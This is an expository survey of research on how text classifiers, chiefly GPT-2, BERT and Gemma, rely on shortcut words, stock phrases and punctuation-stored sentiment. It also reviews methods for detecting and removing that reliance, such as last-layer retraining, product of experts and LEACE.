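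Suppose one selected head gives 60% of its attention to "10" in "4/10", where the information is worth −2, and 10% to "4", where it is worth −0.5. Multiplying each share of attention by the worth of the information gives scores of −1.2 for "10" and −0.05 for "4".

HTA needs one run of the network, whereas LIME needs a run for every altered copy of the text. In tests, HTA and LIME separated planted names from random names about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off.

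The method also detected a shortcut that nobody had planted. One negative review called an actor a "talentless pretty boy" and ended with "Rating: 4/10". HTA scored "10" highest, at 0.869, while LIME ranked "vampire" first and integrated gradients ranked "annoy" first. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that "10" scores higher than "4" because the rating is only clear once both numbers have appeared. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the state at "4" contains nothing about the later "10".

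The same reasoning applies to stock phrases. In "waste of time", the network can only recognise the complete phrase at "time", so HTA might give "time" the highest score and "waste" a low one. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "time" as a negative word. In the reviews without planted names, HTA did tend to give its highest scores to later parts of words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

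The "4/10" example doesn't establish how much the classifier depended on the rating, because the review was hostile throughout and nobody reports changing the rating to see whether the label changed. HTA also leaves out heads below the cut-off and anything that feed-forward blocks add directly.

Eshuijs and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the network makes its decision before it has processed the whole review. The state at the actor's name cannot reflect later words, so any label information there is computed without them. But the label heads work at the last position, and how much they attend to the name depends on the state there, which can reflect the entire review. The network could therefore still reduce the name's influence. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether later processing removes the label information at the name when the context makes it irrelevant.

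### Assembling an idiom in the early layers

An actor's name has its own learned associations, but an idiom's polarity depends on several words together. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) studied how Gemma 2 2B combines the words in eight idioms, including "a piece of cake", "kicked the bucket" and "under the weather".

For each idiom, he wrote one sentence with the idiom ("That was a piece of cake"), one with its meaning ("That was easy") and several that replaced a word in the idiom with a similar one ("That was a slice of cake"). He compared the model's state at the last word of each sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. By layer 4, the similarity between the idiom and its meaning was about 0.6, while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. The model had evidently begun to represent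 the idiom's figurative meaning by then.

Gomes then searched for the connections responsible. Starting from the output and working back, he replaced the information passing along each connection with its value from an altered sentence. He measured

d = similarity before the replacement − similarity after it,

and kept the connection if d was larger than a small threshold in either direction. Finally, he combined the connections found with different altered sentences. He tested only connections between different words, so the search leaves out the processing within a single position, such as the work of the feed-forward blocks.

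Head 0 in layer 2 recurred most often, and patching it lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of the eight idioms. Three heads in layer 1 (heads 2, 3 and 5) each mattered for three or four idioms. These heads mostly carry information from the idiom's earlier word to its last, for example from "kicked" to "bucket". Most of this transfer happened in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5.

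Gomes calls these attention heads idiom heads, but the evidence that they specialise in idioms is limited. The six idioms for which head 0 in layer 2 mattered all have the same structure: a verb or preposition, then "the" or "your", then a noun. The head had no comparable effect on "a piece of cake" or "rocket science". It may connect nouns with the word that governs them in many familiar phrases, including literal ones. The experiment didn't include ordinary phrases such as "opened the door" for comparison, so it can't rule this out.

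He tested whether the head uses a single signal for all idioms. A head's attention to an earlier word depends on how well a query from the current word matches a key from the earlier one. The match score is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The score was 72 for "bucket" and "kicked" and 70 for "boat" and "missed". Mismatched pairs usually scored much lower, such as 18 for "boat" and "kicked". The head therefore responds to particular pairs of words rather than to a general signal for idioms. Scores were also high for some near-idioms, averaging 66 when a similar word replaced "bucket".

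Early processing can also make a later head attend more strongly to another part of the idiom. Gomes calls this augmented reception. In "a piece of cake", for example, information gathered at "cake" in one layer affected how strongly a head in the next layers attended to "piece".

These results show how a model could recognise a fixed phrase without a neuron or feature dedicated to it. Several early heads can combine the words at the phrase's last position, and later blocks can then add the phrase's meaning there. But Gomes measured only similarity to a paraphrase, so the results don't show how an idiom affects a sentiment label.

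### A direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked at what happens to sentiment between the words that express it and the prediction. They started with template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", which the model had to continue with a suitable description of the film. In the simplest version of their method, they averaged the residual stream at the positive adjectives, did the same for the negative ones, and subtracted:

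d = average state at positive adjectives − average state at negative adjectives.

If d is scaled to length 1, the sentiment reading at a position with state x is s = x · d. Four other methods gave similar directions. The most effective of these, distributed alignment search, finds the direction along which swapping readings between positive and negative texts most changes the model's predictions.

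On pairs of phrases from SST, swapping the readings along that direction in one layer reversed 53.5% of the predictions of Pythia 1.4B, another language model. Using a random direction reversed 0.6%, and using the difference of averages reversed 17.4%. The direction came from a few template reviews, yet it also worked on real ones. But methods that supposedly approximate the same direction gave very different results, which suggests that the simpler ones miss a good deal of it.

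Negation also changed the reading. In "You never fail", the reading at "fail" was negative in the first layers of GPT-2 and became positive in later ones. With the direction from distributed alignment search, the sign changed in 96% of 27 such examples. The reading therefore doesn't depend only on the word itself, at least when the negation comes first.

To measure how much predictions depend on the direction, Tigges and colleagues replaced each position's reading with an average one, s̄, and left the rest of the state as it was:

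x′ = x + (s̄ − s)d.

They tested Pythia 2.8B on SST sentences that contained at least one comma and that the model had labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| What they replaced | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Fall in logit difference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reading at every position | 62 | 71 |
| Sentiment reading at commas only | 82 | 18 |
| Entire state at commas only | 81 | 17 |
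| Reading along random directions, every position | Over 99 | Under 1 |

Guessing would give 50%, so removing the sentiment reading everywhere eliminated 76% of the accuracy above chance. In a later version of the study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the same kind of ablation on whole IMDB reviews lowered accuracy from 100% to 57%.

### Sentiment stored at commas and full stops

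Replacing the sentiment readings at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, even though a comma expresses no opinion. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to what they call the summarization motif, in which attention heads gather the sentiment of a clause at a neutral token and later heads read it from that token. Replacing the entire state at the commas had about the same effect as replacing the sentiment reading, so most of what the commas contributed to the label seems to have been sentiment.

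They say that commas carried nearly half of the direction's effect. This is true for accuracy (18 points out of 38), but commas carried only about a quarter of the effect on the logit difference (18% out of 71%). The shares may differ because many sentences were close enough to the boundary for a small change to reverse the label.

Tigges and colleagues separated the phrase from its punctuation more directly in a second experiment. The model read short stories about characters who love or hate parties, and had to predict whether a character would feel excited or nervous about an invitation. The researchers swapped the information that later heads could take from certain positions, while holding the heads' attention fixed. The logit difference fell by 38% when they swapped the information at a phrase such as "John hates parties", by 37% when they swapped it only at the punctuation, and by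 75% when they swapped it everywhere.

The full stop after the statement about parties had more effect, relative to the phrase before it, when more text followed. The ratio was 0.29 with no extra text and 1.15 with 22 irrelevant tokens. The classification of a long review could therefore depend heavily on information summarized at punctuation marks, although the experiment used template stories.

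Other neutral tokens can also hold sentiment that later heads use. In GPT-2 small, heads 7.1 and 7.5 gathered the sentiment of the template reviews at the second "movie", and later heads used the information at that token as well as at the adjective and verb.

Studies of other tasks suggest that models differ in how they use punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about simple facts and rules. They replaced a model's state at the first full stop with its state at the first full stop of another text, then checked whether the model answered as if it had read the other text's first sentence. The swap worked best at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek; in DeepSeek, it succeeded there about 60% of the time. It had almost no effect in Gemma.

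Chauhan and colleagues also found that punctuation was necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. However, the GPT-2 result came largely from the question mark that ended the prompt, where one would expect the information needed for the answer to collect anyway. Tigges and colleagues report that their findings on sentiment held in Gemma, so the task may matter as much as the model.

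*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that removing punctuation from the input also lowers performance on tasks that require knowledge or long contexts. This fits the idea that punctuation stores context, but removing it also makes text harder to parse, which could also explain the drop.

### When a head attends to a full stop

Suppose a classifier processes "The plot is a waste of time. I left early" and a late head attends mainly to the first full stop. The head may be taking a summary of the clause from that position, so the classifier hasn't necessarily learned that full stops are negative. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that HTA can mislead in this way because it scores the position that holds the information, even if the information came from elsewhere.

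A low HTA score for "waste of time" is equally hard to interpret. Earlier heads may have copied the phrase's polarity to the full stop, so the phrase could determine the label even if the late heads don't attend to it. Planted names were easier to trace because the label heads took the information directly from the name.

A head may also attend to a full stop without moving much information from it. When heads have nothing to move, they often direct most of their attention to a few default positions, called attention sinks. In six models that Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Language Models Process Negation*, the last position directed between 64% and 80% of its attention to the first token and itself combined. A researcher therefore has to patch a full stop's state to find out what it contributes.

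A summary at the full stop can be just as shallow as a label taken directly from the phrase, so the comparison of asserted and denied phrases would be useful here. If the full stop holds a summary of the judgement, its sentiment reading should differ between "I call this film a waste of time." and "Nobody could call this film a waste of time." If it holds only the phrase's usual polarity, the two readings should be similar.

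### How the stages might fit together

These experiments seem to describe different stages of the same process.

| Stage | Study | Model | Texts | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling a phrase | Gomes | Gemma 2 2B | Eight idioms in short sentences | Similarity to a paraphrase |
| Gathering a clause's sentiment | Tigges and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 small and Pythia | Templates and film reviews | Predicted sentiment |
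| Adding the label at the last position | Eshuijs and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Reviews with planted names | Predicted label |

On this account, early heads would bring together "waste" and "time" at the last word of the phrase, and feed-forward blocks would add the phrase's meaning. Middle-layer heads would combine this with the rest of the clause and store the result at a comma or full stop. Late heads would carry that result to the last position, where it would change the logits.

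The stages come from different models and tasks, so no single network is known to work this way. A planted actor's name doesn't express a judgement, so any effect it has on the label is a mistake, whereas a stock phrase like "waste of time" usually states the reviewer's opinion. The label heads might process both the same way, or a stock phrase might go through the clause summary while a name bypasses it.

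The closest thing to a complete trace comes from Zhou and colleagues, who studied negation using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" rather than reviews. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, early attention moved "not" to the position of "amphibian". Attention in the middle layers then carried a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the last position, where it favoured answers such as "mammal". But other heads in the late layers promoted words associated with amphibians, such as "frog".

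The models preferred the correct answer for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, but for at least 92% of the prompts without a negation. Zhou and colleagues then blocked the later attention layers from attending to any token except the first and the current one. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. They chose the layer at which to start blocking in each model by accuracy on these same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

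A classifier could fail in the same way on "not a waste of time" if its middle layers represented the negation correctly but late heads still responded to the usual negative polarity of "waste of time". In that case, the incorrect label wouldn't show that the network had failed to process the negation.

The heads involved may also depend on the text. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that switching off certain heads, including head 11 in layer 5, made GPT-2 small much less sensitive to negation on one dataset. On a second dataset, sensitivity increased by the same measure.

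No study appears to have traced a natural review phrase through all three stages in one classifier. A researcher could do this with matched pairs of asserted and denied stock phrases. They could patch the state at "time", then the state at the full stop, and then the paths from the late heads to the label, to find where the denial begins to affect the prediction. If the state at the full stop reflected the denial but the late heads still carried the phrase's usual polarity from "time", that polarity would partly override the judgement the network had already computed.

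## Do other text classifiers rely on shallow phrases, and can the reliance be removed?

In reviews, the wording that predicts a label often also expresses the author's judgement, so it's hard to say when a classifier shouldn't rely on it. In some other tasks, it's clearer which wording shouldn't decide the label. For example, a comment isn't toxic merely because it mentions a religion, and the word "no" doesn't determine whether one sentence contradicts another.

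### Toxic comments

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK, their procedure for finding surface patterns and editing them out of texts, on CivilComments. This dataset has about 269,000 training comments labelled as toxic or not, with annotations for eight demographic identities such as "black" and "Christian". UNMASK found ten patterns, and removing them lowered the probability that both BERT and RoBERTa assigned to the toxic label.

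Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of the toxic label by an average of 43 percentage points. Removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67 points. In the human audit mentioned earlier, 49 of the 50 toxicity edits kept their correct label.

Only the religious keywords are clearly a shortcut. "Muslim" and "Christian" are not insults by themselves, and probably predict toxicity because people often attack believers in comments about religion. "Idiot" usually is the insult, just as "waste of time" usually is the criticism. Removing a comment's harshest word may also make it milder, even if it stays toxic enough to keep its label, so part of the 67-point fall could be correct.

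Still, a fall that large suggests BERT often misses hostility when the usual insults are absent. On IMDB, removing words such as "terrible" changed the probability by less than one point. Long reviews contain plenty of other criticism, whereas a comment's hostility may depend on one or two words.

The 43-point fall is an upper limit on the effect of the religious keywords. When a comment contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so some of the fall may come from removing an insult in the same edit. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, every pattern except interjections still affected BERT.

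### Inference

MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows six of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label in the data. The change is the average shift in BERT's probability for that label when they removed the pattern.

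| Pattern | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Pairs tested | BERT relied on it | RoBERTa relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
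| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test in both networks. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses it. This is true in general, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. Its estimated effect on BERT was larger than the effects of two patterns that passed, and it failed only because the effect wasn't statistically significant with 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time.

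The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported because both models were tested on the same edited pairs. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's estimated changes were all below three points. So two classifiers trained on the same data can rely on different cues.

### Preference data

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Each item includes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Ravuru and Srivastava searched this data for patterns but didn't test a reward model, so their results show only which ones a model could learn to exploit.

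Some of the patterns are stock phrases that don't make an answer right or wrong. "Let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for chosen answers to maths problems, and "In summary," had an odds ratio of 4.94 for rejected answers in a part of the benchmark called Focus.

The largest odds ratio, 161, was for refusals in the safety part. Ravuru and Srivastava's discussion attributes it to apologetic refusals, but their detailed results list it for refusal phrases that answer prompts about personal information. Apologetic wording such as "sorry" had an odds ratio of 25.5. Favouring refusals to prompts about personal information is less clearly a shortcut than favouring "sorry" after any prompt would be, because refusing to disclose personal information is often correct.

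UNMASK can only find patterns that a line of code can detect. A shortcut can also be a concept. For example, if reviews that discuss food are mostly positive, a classifier can learn to treat the subject as praise. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues studied such correlations in language models in 2024, but their method needs a list of concepts in advance, as Ravuru and Srivastava point out.

### Detectors of AI-written text

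A detector of AI-written text has to work from wording, because it classifies text by who produced it rather than by what it means. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines which wording such detectors use. Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B to detect AI text and trained sparse autoencoders on four of its layers. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers kept those whose labels predicted their activations well. A linear classifier then used the remaining features to decide whether a text was AI-written.

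They tested the method on reviews of machine-learning papers, some written by people and some by language models. Most of the strongest cues were single words, punctuation or formatting. A feature labelled as the word "thorough" was active in 79,708 reviews by Llama 3.1 70B and 9,606 by people. Another, for double colons after bold headings, was active in more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Cues for human authorship included "I" at the start of a sentence and "seems".

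Stock phrases mattered more on COLING, a varied collection of texts from 41 language models. In one version of the detector, the top feature responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model", which chatbots use when they decline personal questions. Like "4/10" in a film review, this phrase almost states the label but can mislead when somebody quotes it. Another version relied heavily on software licences and HTML code, which indicate the kind of document more than its author.

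Some features may respond to stock phrases even when their labels don't mention them. Dugan and colleagues had language models turn a subset of the labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of these labels matched almost perfectly, but the others were too broad to varying degrees. A feature labelled "the word thorough" might therefore be active only in a set phrase such as "a thorough evaluation".

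To test whether these cues affected the detectors' decisions, Dugan and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite AI texts. Simply asking it to sound more human reversed at most 8.7% of the decisions. Three rounds of rewriting guided by the active features reversed 60%, 22% and 97% for three versions of a detector trained on Llama's paper reviews. The paper's discussion gives a range of 60% to 100% for all conditions, but its appendix reports the 22% as an exception.

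The detectors also differed in how well their cues transferred to new data. On COLING, features from the fine-tuned detector scored an F1 of 96.8 on familiar data but only 75.4 on the final test set. (F1 combines the proportion of flagged texts that are AI-written with the proportion of AI-written texts that are flagged.) Features from the language model before fine-tuning scored 91.0 on the familiar data and 92.2 on the final test set. The detector had evidently learned cues specific to its training data during fine-tuning.

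Dugan and colleagues are unsure which features count as spurious in this task. Formatting doesn't indicate the quality of a paper review, but if a language model always formats its reviews the same way, the formatting is evidence that the model wrote them. Whether to use that evidence depends on how long the model is likely to keep that format and how many people also use it.

### Should any single word predict a label?

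Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a much stricter standard. They argue that in a proper test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. With two labels, this means

p(positive | word) = 0.5 for every word.

Their reason is that context can reverse the effect of any word. "Amazing" can appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, so a competent reader wouldn't classify a review as positive just because it contains that word.

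They test for violations by comparing p̂, the proportion of texts containing the word that have a given label, with the proportion p₀ expected if the word were uninformative:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[ p₀(1 − p₀) / n ],

where n is the number of occurrences. If 60% of the texts with a word are positive and p₀ is 0.5, z is 2.0 for 100 occurrences and 6.3 for 1,000. Correcting for the 28,000 words in SNLI, the inference dataset they studied, puts the cut-off at about 5. The same correlation therefore passes unnoticed in a small dataset and counts as an artefact in a large one.

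They attribute such correlations to biased selection. Suppose people collecting reviews start with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews containing "amazing", but discard each negative one with probability r. The proportion of the remaining reviews that are positive becomes 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.75, the proportion is 80%, and collecting more reviews in the same way won't lower it.

This explanation doesn't suit sentiment very well, because nobody has to discard anything for "amazing" to predict praise. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a simple grammar for sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". A positive sentence has either a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious"), with probability β₊, or a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has either a plain verb and a negative adjective,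 with probability β₋, or a negated verb and a positive adjective. If the two labels are equally common,

p(positive | positive adjective) = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋).

If people write "was" rather than "wasn't" 90% of the time in both positive and negative sentences, a sentence with a positive adjective is positive 90% of the time. Neither the verb nor the adjective would predict the label only if both rates were exactly 50%, so that diners wrote "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Eisenstein concludes that uninformative words are extremely rare in realistic language, so researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful.

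He contrasts "pizza" with "amazing". Both words may predict praise if reviewers like pizza, but changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't change the verdict, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. By this reasoning, "based on a true story" resembles "pizza", and "waste of time" resembles "amazing".

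Gardner and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a system built to classify reviews accurately benefits from using "amazing", and that the correlation is a problem only when the aim is to test understanding. Their standard is therefore reasonable for designing a test set, where a researcher could write half the examples containing "waste of time" so that they deny it, but it is too strict as a description of what a good sentiment classifier should learn.

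They also examined the IMDB contrast sets described earlier. Words predicted labels about as strongly in the edited reviews as in the originals. Their theory suggests that edits remove such correlations only if they change the label about half the time, but every IMDB edit changed it. However, the editors presumably replaced criticism with praise, so the words still matched the verdicts, as they should.

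### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the difference between "pizza" and "amazing" into two probabilities:

- Necessity: for a text that has the feature and label y, the probability that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- Sufficiency: for a text that has neither the feature nor label y, the probability that adding the feature would make y the correct label.

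A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is classed as irrelevant. Negation in an inference task is often necessary but not sufficient. Without the "not" in "The differential will not grow", a reader can't tell whether the sentence contradicts the one before it. A classifier should respond to "not", but it shouldn't predict a contradiction whenever "not" appears.

Ravuru and Srivastava view MNLI differently, treating negation and shared words as logically independent of the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues seem closer to the truth about negation, because removing "not" while keeping the label requires rewriting the sentence, as removing "terrible" from a negative review does.

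"Waste of time" is clearly necessary to the verdict in a one-line review, but replacing it in a long review with several other complaints would leave the verdict unchanged. Its necessity would then be close to zero, the same as a director's name, so the measure doesn't distinguish a redundant phrase from an irrelevant one. To tell them apart in long reviews, a researcher would have to remove the other criticism before estimating necessity.

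Testing a necessary feature is also harder because the researcher has to change the words around it, and the choice of those words can greatly affect the result. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on sentence pairs that shared most of their words, but in which the first sentence didn't imply the second. It labelled 93.6% correctly when the pairs came from MNLI, but only 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set with constructions that are rare in MNLI. A sentiment classifier that fails on "Nobody could call this film a waste of time" might also be failing because the sentence is unusual.

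### Retraining the last layer

One repair that takes little compute is to freeze the whole network except its last layer, then retrain that layer on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava adopted this method, deep feature reweighting, from Kirichenko and colleagues. For each pattern, they sorted the CivilComments training data into toxic and non-toxic comments, with and without the pattern. They cut these four groups to equal size and pooled them across all the patterns. In the new data, a religious keyword is as common in non-toxic comments as in toxic ones, so the keyword alone does little to help the last layer predict toxicity.

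Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups defined by the two labels and the eight identities. For BERT it rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from reducing BERT's reliance on identity terms. Before the repair, its worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so its biggest failure was missing toxicity. A classifier that treated "Christian" as a sign of toxicity would instead tend to flag harmless comments. If toxic comments are a minority in the original data, retraining on equal numbers would make BERT more likely to predict "toxic" regardless of the patterns. Using groups based on ten insult words, none of them identity terms, also raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, though this result varied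 by about seven points between runs.

The same repair hurt BERT on MNLI, where its worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. This happened even though retraining had reduced BERT's response to the confirmed patterns, apparently those from MNLI, by 62%. A classifier can therefore rely less on a shortcut and still get worse at its task. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the MNLI cues are spread across three labels in a way that retraining one layer can't correct.

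A stock phrase that is also an evaluation poses a similar risk. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "waste of time" and 950 of them are negative. Balancing keeps the 50 positive reviews but only 50 of the negative ones. If the frozen layers represent whether the reviewer denied the phrase, the last layer can learn to use that information. Otherwise, the best it can do is give the phrase little weight, which makes the classifier less certain about the many reviews whose writers meant it.

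Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on IMDB with eight patterns of sentiment words. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.1% to 91.9%. On other data, it rose from 87.8% to 89.0% for SST-2, but fell from 91.4% to 90.7% for Yelp and from 79.0% to 75.3% for tweets. These figures come from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Down-weighting examples the shortcut solves

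Another repair changes how much each training example counts. In a product of experts, a small model receives only the shortcut patterns and predicts the label from them. During training, researchers multiply its probabilities by those of the main classifier:

p(label) ∝ p_main(label) · p_shortcut(label).

They compute the penalty from the product, then use the main classifier alone once training is over.

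Suppose the main classifier gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.5, and the shortcut model gives it 0.9. After rescaling, the product is 0.9. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the main classifier's logit difference is 1 minus this probability, so it is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the main classifier by itself. If the shortcut model instead gives the correct label 0.1, the size of the gradient is 0.9. The main classifier therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

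This worked best on MNLI. Before the repair, BERT labelled 52.4% of HANS correctly, hardly better than always answering that the first sentence implied the second. A product of experts raised its HANS accuracy to 63.8%, and a version that also reweighted groups reached 65.0%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by about one percentage point.

On CivilComments, the product of experts raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to only 66.0%. Ravuru and Srivastava also compared UNMASK's patterns with three simpler sets, using the same repair. The model repaired with UNMASK's patterns was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, by up to 5.9 points. They attribute this to a weaker link between identity and toxicity, which leads the model to raise fewer false alarms but miss more abuse aimed at the same groups.

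For sentiment, the shortcut model would easily classify a review that says only "A waste of time", so the main classifier would learn little from that review. It would learn more from reviews that deny or quote the phrase, and might come to treat the phrase as weaker evidence than it is. This doesn't seem to have happened on IMDB, where accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the patterns there were single words, not stock phrases.

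### Removing a feature from the representation

Researchers can also delete information from the network's activations. The simplest method sets the reading along the unwanted direction to zero. Similarly, Tigges and colleagues replaced sentiment readings with an average reading. LEACE, which Ravuru and Srivastava used, calculates a projection intended to stop any linear classifier from recovering the feature.

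Removal works well only if the unwanted direction is separate from the useful ones. Suppose the direction for "terrible" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for general disapproval. Deleting the "terrible" direction shortens the disapproval direction to √(1 − 0.8²), or 60% of its original length, even in reviews that never use the word.

This fits Ravuru and Srivastava's results from applying LEACE to the sentiment words. Accuracy fell by 20 points on IMDB, as mentioned earlier. It also fell from 91.4% to 79.9% on Yelp and from 79.0% to 62.8% on tweets. On MNLI, LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points. On CivilComments, where many of the patterns were identity terms, it raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%. Joshi and colleagues likewise report that removing a necessary feature significantly lowers performance, while removing irrelevant ones is effective.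 The planted actors' names were irrelevant in this sense, which may be why switching off a few attention heads removed most of their effect with almost no loss in performance.

Sparse autoencoder features offer a more selective way to remove this reliance, because a person can read each feature's label and decide whether to remove it. Dugan and colleagues designed their detector partly for this purpose. They cite a recommendation by Kantamneni and colleagues to remove all formatting features, but they don't test whether removing the features a person judges irrelevant makes the detector more reliable. Their own filter removes features with inaccurate labels, so it can leave in shortcuts that are accurately labelled.

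Removing a sentiment classifier's feature labelled "the phrase 'waste of time'" would also remove some of the classifier's ability to judge sentiment if the feature were also active on complaints without stock phrases. Running the two-by-two test on the feature first would show whether it is.

All these repairs require access to the training process or the network's activations. Someone who labels reviews by sending instructions to a commercial language model usually has neither. They can still run the same paired sentences through the model to test whether it relies on the phrase or the judgement, but to correct a failure they would have to change the instructions or use a different model.
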